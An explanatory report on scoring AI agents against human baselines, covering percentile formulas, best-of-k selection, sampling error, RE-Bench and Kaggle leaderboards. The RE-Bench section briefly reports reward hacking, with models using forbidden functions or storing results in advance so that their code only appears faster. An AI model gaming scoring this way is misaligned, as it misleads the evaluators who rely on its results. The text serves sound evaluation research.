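# Scoring AI agents against human baselines on long software and research tasks

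## How an AI agent is ranked against people

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a command line. The scaffold is the software that gives the model those tools, along with memory and instructions. Researchers now test agents on software and research tasks that take a skilled person hours or days. A raw result on such a task, such as a prediction error of 0.31, is hard to interpret for anyone who has not worked on the task. Evaluators therefore often have people attempt the same task and report how the agent ranks among them. These people's results are called the human baseline.

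An agent reported to be "at the 80th percentile of experts" beat 80% of the scores in some collection, and the evaluator counts the people behind those scores as experts. Readers can't tell from the percentile alone how many people were in the comparison, how much time they and the agent each had, how many attempts the agent made, or by how much the higher-scoring experts beat it. For example, the people may have had an afternoon while the agent had a week and fifty attempts.

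The choice of reference group, the set of people whose results an AI agent is ranked against, can alone greatly change the agent's rank. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it reported a score near the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing test for US lawyers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced that figure to a comparison with people who sat the Illinois exam in February. Many of them had failed the previous July, and as a group they score well below test-takers in general. Tech Brew (2024) reported from the same research that, against people who sat a July exam, the same answers ranked at the 69th percentile overall and around the 48th on the essays.

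### Building the score

The evaluator first chooses the tasks, and this choice affects the agent's rank. *EurekAgent* (2026), a paper on an agent for scientific discovery, used seven contests from MLE-bench, a benchmark of past competitions from the data science site Kaggle. On those seven, an older system called Famou-Agent 2.0 beat the median human entrant 95% of the time. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) lists the same agent, running the same model, at 86%. Some of the gap may arise because *EurekAgent* quotes the upper end of other agents' reported ranges. The rest presumably comes from the selection of contests.

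The evaluator then needs human results to compare with the agent's. One option is to recruit baseliners, people who attempt a benchmark task to create a human baseline. Another is to reuse results that people produced for other reasons. *MLE-bench* (2024), for example, compares each agent with the stored Kaggle leaderboard, as if the agent had entered the contest at the time. A third is to hold a new contest, as Luo, Du and colleagues did in *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), with 17 data science challenges from six industries.

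The right human reference group depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because its aim is to place AI systems within the whole range of human cognition. That sample would be a poor reference group for a task like speeding up the training of a neural network, since most such adults could not start on it. Evaluators of long technical tasks use specialists instead, so "human" in their headlines refers to a much narrower group than the word suggests.

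Both sides then need a budget, which is the time, computing power or money allowed for an attempt. Burnell and colleagues ask for the same conditions on both sides, including instructions, response format and access to tools, but actual comparisons are often less strict. In the AgentDS contest, teams of up to four people had ten days, up to 100 submissions per challenge and any AI tools they liked. The autonomous agents that Luo and colleagues later ranked against them had ten minutes per challenge and no human help. The ranking therefore doesn't show how the same agents would do with ten days, or against people working without AI.

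Luo and colleagues do state these conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 benchmark reports for models that handle images and text. Of these, 49 give a human baseline, and only one of those states a time limit for the people. Those benchmarks mostly involve short questions. On a task that takes days, omitting the time limit would make the comparison nearly impossible to interpret.

With tasks, people and budgets in place, the evaluator scores both sides by the same rule and computes the agent's percentile rank, the share of the reference group that the agent's score beats. Ties usually count as half:

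PR = 100 × (B + ½T) / N

Here B is the number of people who scored lower than the agent, T is the number who scored the same, and N is the size of the reference group. If five people score 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4 and the agent scores 3, then B = 2, T = 2 and N = 5, and the percentile rank is 60.

The documentation of SciPy, a widely used library for scientific computing, applies other conventions to these same five scores. Counting only the people strictly below gives 40, counting everyone at or below gives 80, and averaging the ranks of the tied scores gives 70. The choice matters because ties are common on hard tasks, where many people fail outright. If half the baseliners score zero and the agent also scores zero, the half-ties rule puts the agent at the 25th percentile. Counting only the people strictly below puts it at 0, and counting everyone at or below puts it at 50.

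Luo and colleagues use another formula, q = (n + 1 − r) / n, where r is the rank and n is the number of entrants. The winner gets 1 and the last entrant gets 1/n. An agent that beats eight of ten people ranks third among 11 entrants and gets 9/11, or 0.82, compared with 0.80 under the usual formula.

All of these formulas discard the distances between scores. On a Kaggle contest about converting written English into its spoken form, *MLE-World* (2026) places an accuracy of 0.964 at the 6th percentile and an accuracy of 0.990 at the 47th. On another contest, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) gives a median human score of 0.953 and a gold-medal cutoff of 0.956. A trivial technical gain can move an agent past half the field when human scores are this close together, but a large gain may not change its rank when they are far apart.

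### Combining several tasks

A benchmark usually has more than one task, so the evaluator has to combine several results into one number. Two natural methods are to average the agent's percentile ranks across the tasks, or to average each participant's scores across the tasks and then find the agent's percentile rank among those averages. The two methods can give very different results, as the invented scores below show.

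| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 95 | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| Person B | 90 | 50 | 43 | 61 |
| Person C | 45 | 92 | 49 | 62 |
| Person D | 50 | 47 | 92 | 63 |
| Person E | 40 | 80 | 75 | 65 |
| Agent | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Agent's percentile rank | 60 | 60 | 60 | 100 |

The agent beats three of the five people on each task, so its average percentile rank is 60. Its average score is still higher than any of theirs, because each person is excellent at some tasks and weak at others, while the agent is decent at all of them.

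Psychologists met this problem long ago in intelligence testing. Schneider (2016), in *Why Are WJ IV Cluster Scores More Extreme Than the Average*, compares it to a decathlon: an athlete who comes second in all ten events will probably win overall. The cause is that averages vary less from person to person than single scores do. If k tasks have the same spread σ, and results on any two of them correlate at ρ, the standard deviation of a person's average is

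σ × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

which is smaller than σ unless ρ is 1. The same distance above the mean therefore beats more people on the average than on a single task. Take an agent at the 80th percentile on each of ten tasks, and assume that human scores follow a normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.3 between tasks, the agent's average score stands at about the 92nd percentile. With a correlation of 0.8 it stands at about the 82nd. The effect also works downwards, so an agent somewhat below the median on every task will look worse on the combined score.

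An agent can be ranked against people across several tasks in two valid ways. Averaging its percentile ranks on the individual tasks shows how it compares with people on a typical task. Ranking its average score against people's average scores shows how it compares with people who must do all the tasks themselves. The second method works only if the same people attempted every task and the scores are on scales that can sensibly be added. When tasks are long, different people often do different tasks, so only the first method is available. Comparing a "60th percentile" from one benchmark with a "90th" from another therefore requires knowing which method each benchmark used.

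The AgentDS results combine both steps. Luo and colleagues average each entrant's q over the challenges in an industry, then over the six industries, and rank the entrants by the result. Their best agent, a data analysis tool called MorphMind running Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 0.510 and placed 9th, ahead of 21 of the 29 teams, or at about the 72nd percentile. The median team averaged only 0.156, largely, it seems, because a team scored 0 on any challenge for which it submitted nothing. This rule considerably helps an agent that submits something for every challenge. Even GPT-4o, a 2024 model that wrote a single program per challenge, came 14th.

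Some score ranges also had few human teams. Models with averages of 0.415, 0.391 and 0.325 all ranked 11th because no human team had an average between 0.325 and 0.415.

### Sampling error with few baseliners

Twenty-nine teams is a large reference group for long tasks. If an evaluator instead recruits ten experts and the agent beats eight, the agent is at the 80th percentile of those ten. But most readers will want to know what share of all such experts it would beat.

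An agent that beats eight of ten human baseliners would beat some share p of the wider population of experts. If the baseliners are random draws from that population and the agent's score is fixed, the number of baseliners it beats follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a weighted coin. The "exact" method uses this distribution to find a 95% interval for p. The lower limit is the value of p at which the agent would have a 2.5% chance of beating eight or more of the ten, and the upper limit is the value at which it would have a 2.5% chance of beating eight or fewer. *Metaprop*, which describes a statistics package, gives the limits in a form that software can compute directly. For eight out of ten, the lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of the beta distribution Beta(8, 3), and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(9, 2).

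Faust (1990), in *Tables of Confidence Limits for Proportions*, printed the results for every sample size up to 100. The small ones are sobering:

| Baseliners beaten | Lower limit for p | Upper limit for p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% | 100% |
| 2 of 2 | 15.8% | 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 28.4% | 99.5% |
| 8 of 10 | 44.4% | 97.5% |
| 10 of 10 | 69.2% | 100% |

An agent that beats eight out of ten experts could be slightly worse than the typical expert, or better than all but one in forty. Even if it beats all ten, it's possible that three in ten of all experts would beat it. If p is the share of all experts the agent would beat, its chance of beating ten in a row is p¹⁰, which falls to 2.5% when p is about 0.69. Testing against more people narrows the range slowly. Beating 80 out of 100 gives a 95% interval for p of roughly 71% to 87%.

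The usual textbook approximation, which relies on the normal distribution, is unreliable for small samples. It gives an interval of 55% to 105% for eight out of ten, and one of zero width for ten out of ten. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this approximation on simulated data and found that even with 100 observations its "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a different approximation that works well in small samples, and consider the exact method overly cautious. The Wilson interval for eight out of ten is about 49% to 94%, which is narrower than the exact interval but still too wide to support a claim about the 80th percentile of experts in general. Bowyer and colleagues were writing about numbers of test questions, but the arithmetic is the same for numbers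 of people.

These intervals are also optimistic, because they depend on the two assumptions above. Baseliners are seldom a random sample of any population. The AgentDS contest attracted more than 400 registrations, and the 80 people on teams that submitted successfully may well differ from those who dropped out. The agent's score is not fixed either. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven leading models on 36 long research tasks and found that performance varied substantially from run to run. An agent that beat eight people in one run might beat five in the next, and the binomial interval does not account for this variation.

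Pooling results over tasks helps less with this problem than the number of comparisons suggests. Suppose two people attempt each of five tasks and the agent wins eight of the ten comparisons. The two comparisons on a given task share the same agent run and difficulties, so they tend to have the same result. If they always did, the ten comparisons would carry no more information than five, and the relevant row of the table would be "4 of 5", with a lower limit of 28%.

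*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires developers who use a human baseline to state how many people took part and what their qualifications were. It also recommends that developers set the sample size in advance with a power calculation, which works out how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

### Other ways of using a human baseline

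Evaluators can avoid ranks. A normalised score is a raw result rescaled so that fixed points become 0 and 1:

normalised score = (result − starting point) / (reference − starting point)

If the starting code takes 100 seconds to run, a strong reference solution takes 20 and the agent gets the time down to 40, its normalised score is 0.75. Unlike a percentile rank, this score reflects how far apart the results are, and it needs only one good reference solution. Its weakness is that it depends on which starting and reference results are used. *Buildrix* (2026), a building engineering benchmark, has a similar problem, though its scoring is not exactly the same. Agents averaged 78 points on its eight tasks and engineers averaged 84, with the agents matching or beating the engineers on three. On two of those three, the engineers scored only 27 and 56 because the passing thresholds were close to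 their results, and different thresholds would have given the same work different scores.

Another measure is the share of tasks on which an agent beats the median human. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports 51.56% for its agent on MLE-bench. The measure is simple and fairly robust, but it counts a result just above the median the same as a winning one, and an agent can reach the maximum score while it still has much room to improve. On the seven contests in *EurekAgent*, the first version of Famou-Agent beat the median every time but won a medal in only 71% of cases.

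METR, an evaluator, measures the length of a task by how long people need to complete it. It fits a curve that predicts an agent's success rate from task length, then reports the agent's time horizon, which is the task length at which the predicted success rate is a stated value, usually 50%.

All of these measures are harder to build for long tasks, most obviously because of the human time required. Having just two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. Even then, two people per task is very few. If an agent beats both, the exact method shows only that it would beat at least 16% of such specialists. A median of two people is just as unreliable, and so is an estimate of how long the task takes a person when one finished in 20 hours and the other in 50.

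Budgets also become harder to match as tasks get longer. On a ten-minute puzzle, the evaluator has little to decide. Over eight hours, a person typically follows one line of work, waits for programs to finish, and gets tired, while an agent may complete its first attempt in twenty minutes. The evaluator can stop the agent there, tell it to keep improving the same solution, or start it afresh two dozen times and keep the best result, which is known as best-of-k. All three options fit within the eight hours, but the agent's rank against the same people can differ between them. Matching money instead of hours would change the comparison again. An average agent run in *Buildrix* cost $0.58, which would pay for about 21 seconds of an engineer's time at $100 an hour.

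## Agents against machine learning engineers in RE-Bench

RE-Bench is a set of seven tasks in machine learning research engineering, the work of making AI models train faster and perform better. METR published it in 2024 with the results of 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. Google DeepMind was still comparing new models with those attempts in late 2025.

METR calls each task an environment. The participant, human or agent, gets a machine with some starting code or a faulty model, a scoring rule, and the instruction to score as high as possible. An expert also prepared a reference solution for each environment, taking much longer than eight hours. The benchmark's code repository, METR's *RE-Bench* (2024), lists the starting and reference results:

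| Environment | What the participant improves | Starting result | Reference result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Runtime of a script that trains a language model | 272 s | 94 s |
| Optimize a kernel | Runtime of a small program for graphics processors | 4.76 ms | 1.6 ms |
| Fix embedding | Prediction error of a corrupted language model | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| Restricted architecture | Prediction error of a model built without division or exponentiation | 7.64 | 4.6 |
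| Scaling law | Forecast of the best settings for a large training run, using only small ones | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Finetune GPT-2 | Win rate of a small chatbot against two rival versions | 54% | 85% |
| Rust scaffolding | Share of programming contest problems that GPT-3.5 solves | 0% | 13% |

In Optimize LLM Foundry, the participant has to make a script that fine-tunes an existing language model on 1,000 examples run as fast as possible without changing what it does. Agents can run the scoring code during an attempt, so they can try a change, measure the new runtime, and keep or drop the change.

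METR normalises the logarithm of the runtime, with the starting code at 0 and the reference solution at 1. For a runtime of t seconds:

normalised score = ln(272 / t) / ln(272 / 94)

A runtime of 160 seconds gives a score of 0.50, 94 seconds gives 1 and 47 seconds gives 1.65. Each halving of the runtime adds 0.65, however fast the script already is. If METR counted seconds saved instead, the same runtimes would give 0.63, 1 and 1.26. The logarithm gives more credit for later savings, which are usually harder to find.

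Scores can exceed 1, and the highest possible score varies a lot between environments. A chatbot that won every comparison in Finetune GPT-2 would score 1.48, and an agent that solved just 26% of the problems in Rust scaffolding would score 2. An agent that does exceptionally well in one environment can therefore average above 1 across all seven while falling short of the reference solution in most of them.

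According to METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), METR recruited its experts from its staff's professional networks, applicants for its research jobs, and graduate students it contacted. All had professional experience in machine learning, and METR matched them to environments by expertise. They worked on nearly the same setup as the agents but could also use AI language models, so the human baseline shows what specialists could do with the AI tools of 2024.

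METR asked the experts to reach a good score within two hours and the best score they could within eight, which gave it two measurements from each attempt. METR acknowledges that this may have lowered both scores, because the experts had to balance quick gains against slower but better plans.

### From scores to percentiles

The experts averaged 0.64 after eight hours, but their results varied widely. METR reported that 18% of the 71 attempts (about 13) scored zero and 24% (about 17) matched or beat the reference solution.

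An agent that scores zero ties with the bottom 18% of expert attempts, which puts it at the 9th percentile if ties count as half. Any positive score beats all of those attempts, so it is at or above the 18th percentile. A score of 1 beats the 76% of attempts that fell short of the reference solution, which puts it near the 76th percentile, or slightly higher if some experts scored exactly 1.

Low percentiles on RE-Bench thus mean less than they seem to. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) placed an agent running that Chinese model at the 24th percentile of experts, with eight hours on each side. An agent at that level in the full set of 71 would have beaten about 17 attempts, of which 13 had achieved nothing. Among the attempts that made any progress, it would have beaten roughly one in fourteen. (METR left out one environment in this evaluation, so the match is approximate.)

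DeepSeek-R1, a later model trained to reason at length before answering, scored at the 28th percentile. But METR gave it 16 hours per environment for that result, twice the time used for DeepSeek-V3's, so the four-point difference can't be attributed to the model alone.

Imprecision is a bigger problem. The 71 human attempts are spread over seven environments, so each has only about ten, and beating one more human attempt raises an agent by about ten percentile points in that environment. The binomial interval around a percentile from ten attempts is also wide.

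Pooling all 71 attempts gives a smoother scale, but it mixes environments of different difficulty. Suppose half the experts beat the reference solution in one environment and none reach it in another. A score of 1 would then be at the 50th percentile in the first environment and above every expert in the second. Combining the two would put it at the 75th percentile, which describes neither environment. A separate percentile for each environment, with the number of attempts beside it, is rougher but easier to interpret.

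### Results at two, eight and 32 hours

METR tested agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, two of the strongest models of late 2024. With a total of two hours per environment, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

The best agent's fourfold lead at two hours was over experts who had made little progress, and ratios of normalised scores can be very large when one score is close to zero. The experts averaged 0.64 at eight hours, and the best agent scored just below that. Best-of-k scores don't fall as the budget grows, so the best agent's two-hour score was also below 0.64. The experts' two-hour average was a quarter of that score, so it was below 0.16, which is less than a sixth of the progress from the starting code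 to the reference solution.

Agents did well early because they started quickly. METR found that they produced and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people, who first had to read unfamiliar code and decide what to try. The agents also had real technical knowledge. One of them wrote a faster kernel than any of the human experts did.

Extra time helped the agents less than it helped people because, in METR's setup, an agent with a long budget made many short, separate attempts and kept the best one. For the DeepSeek models, METR divided budgets of one, two and four hours into half-hour runs. Each run began from the original starting code, with no memory of the others, so the agent couldn't build on its earlier runs. A person in the eighth hour could build on seven hours of work.

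The human scores beyond eight hours are also constructed, since no expert worked for 16 or 32 hours. METR estimated the 16-hour score by taking the better result of two different experts, and the 32-hour score by taking the best result of four.

Taking the best result from a group of experts raised the human score a great deal because the experts were so uneven. If 24% of attempts reach the reference solution and all environments are equally hard, the chance that at least one of four random attempts does so is 1 − 0.76⁴, or 67%. The chance is lower if the environments differ in difficulty. A score of 1 therefore beats about 76% of single experts, but it might beat as few as a third of groups of four. The 32-hour comparison was between many short agent runs and the best member of a small group of people, so it doesn't measure what one engineer would do with four working days.

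### How best-of-k changes a percentile

If an agent spends a two-hour budget on four half-hour runs that score 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the evaluator records the best score, 0.7, although the average is 0.3.

A single set of four runs depends on luck, so evaluators often make more runs than they need and resample them. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind made 24 two-hour runs per environment, drew random samples of 16, and took the highest score in each sample. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses the spread of those highest scores for its confidence intervals. If the draws were made with replacement, as is usual with this technique, the best of the 24 runs appeared in about half of the samples. Such an estimate depends heavily on one or two lucky runs, and resampling cannot produce a score higher than the best of the 24.

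Keeping the best run has a large effect on an agent's rank against single human attempts. Consider an agent that is exactly as good as a randomly chosen expert, in the sense that its runs and the experts' attempts come from the same distribution of scores. One run has an expected percentile of 50. Now let the agent make k runs and compare the best of them with one random expert. There are k + 1 results in all, and each is equally likely to be the highest. The expert has the highest with probability 1/(k + 1), so the agent wins with probability

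k / (k + 1)

This is also the agent's expected percentile, on a scale from 0 to 1. Integration gives the same result. A single run's percentile is uniformly distributed, so the chance that all k runs fall below u is uᵏ. The highest of the k percentiles therefore has density k·uᵏ⁻¹, and its mean is the integral of k·uᵏ from 0 to 1, which is k/(k + 1). The derivation ignores ties, which change the answer very little once k is above 1.

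| Runs (k) | Expected percentile of the best run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 67 |
| 4 | 80 |
| 16 | 94 |
| 64 | 98 |

An agent reported at the 80th percentile with k = 4, or at the 94th with k = 16, may therefore be no better per run than the average expert in the sample.

Best-of-k scoring especially favors unreliable agents. If an agent fails outright in three runs out of four, beating nobody, and performs like a random expert in the fourth, its expected percentile is 12.5 on a single run and about 77 on the best of 16.

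Real agents show a milder form of this. Li and colleagues tested seven models on 36 research tasks. The strongest and weakest models differed by 0.237 in their average score over three runs, but by only 0.122 when the best of the three counted. The top model's score rose from 0.739 to 0.790, while the lowest score among the seven rose from 0.502 to 0.668. Comparing models by their best runs therefore understates the difference a user can expect from a single run.

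Whether this is unfair depends on whether the agent could have identified its best attempt without help. In most RE-Bench environments it could, because the scoring code is available during the work. A user who cares only about the final script can run an agent 16 times and keep the fastest script. In the scaling law environment, however, the participant doesn't see the score before submitting. Agents tended to do well there through lucky guesses, and with enough runs one guess was bound to be good. METR dropped the environment from its DeepSeek evaluations for this reason. Google DeepMind kept it but used the mean of the runs.

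Keeping the best run also increases the danger from reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting the scoring or the environment instead of doing the intended task. METR has seen models use forbidden functions, or store results in advance so that their code only appears to run faster. If 5% of an agent's runs cheated in this way and cheating gave the top score, the best of 16 runs would be a cheating run 56% of the time. METR reviewed some of the DeepSeek-R1 runs by hand and noticed no cheating, though a review like this is of little use unless it includes the winning runs.

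### Whether equal hours make a fair match

METR applied best-of-k to people too, which removes only part of the agent's advantage. If all scores come from the same distribution, the best of k agent runs beats the best of m human attempts with probability k/(k + m). Four runs against four attempts would be an even contest. But in 32 hours an agent can make 64 half-hour runs, while the human side gets four eight-hour attempts. If the agent's half-hour runs were as good as an expert's full day, the agent would win 94% of the time (64/68). The probability is the same at eight hours, when the agent gets 16 runs and the human side gets one attempt.

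In the 2024 result, the agents had several times as many attempts as the experts at 32 hours and still scored clearly lower, so their typical run must have been far weaker than a typical expert attempt.

The best argument for giving agents and engineers equal hours is that a training run takes the same time on a given machine whoever starts it. Equal hours on the same hardware therefore give both a roughly equal chance to run experiments, which are a large part of this work. Equal hours also fit the practical question of whether a person or an agent should use a machine that is free until tomorrow morning.

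Hours are a less natural unit for the agent's own thinking. How fast a model generates text depends on the company hosting it, and METR notes that its RE-Bench results are sensitive to this. It ran DeepSeek-R1 through an outside provider whose speed varied, and a faster provider could have raised the agent's percentile without any change to the model. The evaluator also decides how to divide the agent's time, whereas the experts could not test several ways of spending their day and then enter the best one. METR chose half-hour runs for DeepSeek after a little experimentation, and used two-hour runs for o1 at longer budgets.

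Long time budgets also put the human baseline at a disadvantage. METR's 32-hour estimate uses the best result from four people, who each spend their first hours learning the same code. One person working for four days would learn it only once and could then pursue a plan that takes more than eight hours. That person might do better than the best of the four, though a person can also get stuck on a bad idea for four days. METR warns that its estimates above eight hours may not reflect what people could do with more time.

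Giving agents and humans equal hours seems reasonable at two and eight hours, where people actually worked for that long. At 32 hours the match is much less exact, and the result depends on how the evaluator divides the time. Matching by money would usually favour the agents. At any budget, an evaluator can make the comparison clearer by reporting the agent's average run alongside its best one.

### Models since 2024

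Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview are now two years old, and newer agents do far better. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a table built from METR's published run logs, gives the share of runs in which each model passed a set threshold:

| Model | Share of runs passed |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 9% |
| o3 | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
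| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

The two models at the top of the table date from 2024, and Opus 4.6 dates from early 2026. The figures are pass rates for individual runs, without best-of-k selection. Converting them to percentiles would require the human results for each environment and the exact threshold.

Google DeepMind reports normalised scores instead. It uses five of the seven environments, leaving out Finetune GPT-2 and Rust scaffolding because they need internet access, and gives the agent 32 hours in the form of 16 two-hour runs. On this basis Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 and its successor 1.27, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the successor's model card. (A model card, or system card, is the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results.)

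Best-of-k scoring can account for much of the difference between Gemini 3 Pro's 1.04 and a pass rate of 35%. If each run had an independent 35% chance of passing, at least one of 16 would pass 99.9% of the time. The actual chances vary between environments, and METR and Google used different sets of environments, but the example shows how much better the best run can be than a typical one.

Gemini 3 Pro's average of 1.04 should be compared with METR's human estimate for 32 hours, because Google's figure is the best of 16 runs over 32 hours. The 76th percentile of experts does not apply to this average because it refers to one person's single eight-hour attempt. METR's 32-hour human estimate was twice the best agent's score, and the best agent had already come close to 0.64 at eight hours, so the human estimate must have been above 1. Gemini 3 Pro was probably somewhere near the experts on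 equal hours, although the two averages cover different environments.

The Gemini 3.1 Pro card also describes a result in Optimize LLM Foundry. The agent cut the runtime from 300 seconds to 47, half the reference solution's 94 seconds. Google DeepMind describes this as double the human-normalised baseline score, but under METR's logarithmic formula, a runtime of 47 seconds scores about 1.65, or 1.60 with 300 seconds as the starting point, compared with 1 for the reference solution.

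Not all AI companies use RE-Bench. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared the tests used on seven companies' models. Google DeepMind used RE-Bench to test for AI research ability, while OpenAI relied on other tests and an outside evaluation by METR. Google was still using RE-Bench for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. That model is no longer recent, since Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list had reached Gemini 4 Argon by October 2026.

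METR still includes RE-Bench environments in the larger set of tasks it uses to measure time horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts five of them, all public. METR asks developers not to train on them and keeps some solution files behind a password, but the same public page gives the password. Even a developer that respects the request can pick up copies by accident when it collects training data from the web, so high scores from new models need more checking than they did in 2024.

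The high scores also weaken the safety argument that Google DeepMind bases on RE-Bench. The company watches for a model that could do all the work of any of its AI research teams at a comparable cost. RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of that work, so a high score can't show that a model has reached this level. A low score is more useful, because a model that struggles with these bounded tasks is unlikely to speed up AI research much. Google judged both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below its alert threshold. But the argument works only while scores stay low, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97% of its runs. The benchmark is now close to saturation, where it can no longer distinguish the best agents or set an upper limit on their abilities.

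## Agents on Kaggle and other data science leaderboards

A popular Kaggle contest has more than a thousand entrants, compared with about ten human attempts per environment in RE-Bench, and the site keeps their scores for years. OpenAI used these records to build *MLE-bench* in 2024. It lets an evaluator rank an agent against many human entrants without recruiting anyone, but the evaluator has no control over who entered or how hard they tried.

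In a Kaggle contest, the organiser publishes training data with the answers and test data without them. Entrants train a model on the training data and upload its predictions for the test data. A public leaderboard shows provisional scores during the contest, and a private one, based on test data held back until the end, decides the final ranking. OpenAI started from 5,673 finished contests, dropped those run by ordinary users, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. It estimates that an experienced engineer today would need up to two hours to reach a sensible solution for 22 of them, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten hours for 15, excluding model training time.

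### From a raw score to a medal

Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a contest ends. In those cases OpenAI made a new test set from the public training data, usually by setting aside 10% of it. The agent gets the contest description, the remaining training data, 24 hours and a machine with one GPU. It can check that its prediction file has the right format, but it doesn't see a score. The benchmark's grading code then applies the contest's own metric and looks up where the result would fall on the stored private leaderboard.

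The headline number is the share of attempts that would have won a medal. Kaggle's cut-offs depend on the number of teams, and OpenAI applies them to all 75 contests, including some that awarded no medals. For fields of different sizes they work out as follows:

| Teams | Bronze or better | Silver or better | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Top 20 (40%) | Top 10 (20%) | Top 5 (10%) |
| 200 | Top 80 (40%) | Top 40 (20%) | Top 10 (5%) |
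| 500 | Top 100 (20%) | Top 50 (10%) | Top 11 (2.2%) |
| 2,000 | Top 200 (10%) | Top 100 (5%) | Top 14 (0.7%) |

Kaggle awards medals on a sliding scale, so a bronze medal can mean the 60th percentile in a small contest and the 90th in a large one. The scale is meant to make a medal reflect a similar achievement in both.

In one of the 75 contests, entrants build a model to detect whether an aerial photograph contains a cactus. The metric, AUC, is the chance that the model gives a random photograph with a cactus a higher score than a random one without. *MLE-World* discusses a result of 0.99996, meaning that the model misorders four such pairs in 100,000. On the leaderboard, 150 teams have a perfect 1.0, so this result ranks 151st. That is the 87.7th percentile, which implies a field of roughly 1,220 teams. Bronze goes to the top 10%, or 122 places, and teams with perfect scores fill all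 of them, so the agent gets no medal. The silver and gold cut-offs are also 1.0, so the agent would win gold if it ordered the remaining pairs correctly.

OpenAI lists three other contests in which the top score is barely above the median. Partly because of such narrow gaps, some researchers prefer to average percentile ranks. *AIRA_2* (2026) uses 100 × (N − R) / (N − 1) for rank R among N entries, which gives 100 to the winner and 0 to the last entrant. This measure captures progress below the bronze threshold but is more sensitive to the weakest entrants.

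### Casual and abandoned entries

Anyone can enter a Kaggle contest, and many people do so once, to try it out. *Stranded Credentials* (2026) counts 444,698 participations by 197,561 users in 214 contests that ended between 2018 and 2025, or about 2.3 per user. Since some regulars enter dozens, most users must have entered only one or two. *AgentGA* (2026), which reports the share of Kaggle teams its agent beats, warns that the entrants are a mix of serious competitors, casual entries and the output of automated tools, and that the mix varies by contest.

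The effect on a percentile is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share w of the field consists of entries that any working solution beats, and that the agent beats a share p of the serious entrants. Its percentile rank is then

PR = 100 × (w + (1 − w) × p)

| Share of weak entries | Percentile of an agent level with the median serious entrant | Serious entrants it must beat for bronze, large contest | Serious entrants it must beat for bronze, small contest |
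|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 90% | 60% |
| 20% | 60 | 88% | 50% |
| 40% | 70 | 83% | 33% |
| 60% | 80 | 75% | 0% |

Weak entries greatly inflate claims such as "above the median", and they can make bronze in a small contest nearly meaningless. They affect a medal in a large contest much less, because even if 60% of the field had given up early, the agent would still have to beat three quarters of the rest to win one.

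*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a biology contest entry that people and AI developed together. It ranked 123rd of 1,458 teams on the validation leaderboard, in the top 8.4%. Only 617 of those teams also appeared on the final test leaderboard, and among them the entry's validation rank was 83rd, in the top 13.5%. About two thirds of the teams ahead of it went on to the final test, compared with 40% of the teams behind it.

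An evaluator can filter the reference group instead. *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (2024) compares its agent with the 7,311 people who had entered at least three of the same contests. On a chess-style rating system, the agent rated higher than about 82% of them and slightly above the median Kaggle Master. This group is more informative than everyone who ever made a submission, but the 82% can't be compared with a percentile on a full leaderboard.

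Another bias works in the other direction. In contests where Kaggle runs the entrants' code itself, *Stranded Credentials* finds that 11–22% of submissions since 2019 have produced no score. A team that never gets its code to run presumably doesn't appear on the leaderboard, so the human baseline omits some failures. All of an agent's failures count, and in OpenAI's first tests even the best agent produced a valid submission in only 83% of its attempts.

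### Newer tools and published solutions

The people on these leaderboards used the methods available at the time. An agent in 2026 can use pretrained models that did not exist when many of the contests took place, so a result that won gold then may now be routine. OpenAI acknowledges this and rates how difficult each contest would be for an engineer today, which helps readers judge the tasks but does not change the medal cut-offs.

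Kaggle winners also often publish their methods, and other entrants post working code. For at least two of the contests, both about abusive comments, even the original test answers are public. All of this may be in a model's training data. OpenAI forbids agents from looking up solutions during a run or writing predictions without training a model. It used a language model to check the logs for violations, and compared the agents' code with the top 50 public notebooks from each contest. Human reviewers dismissed every violation the language model flagged, and no medal-winning code was more than 60% similar to any of the notebooks.

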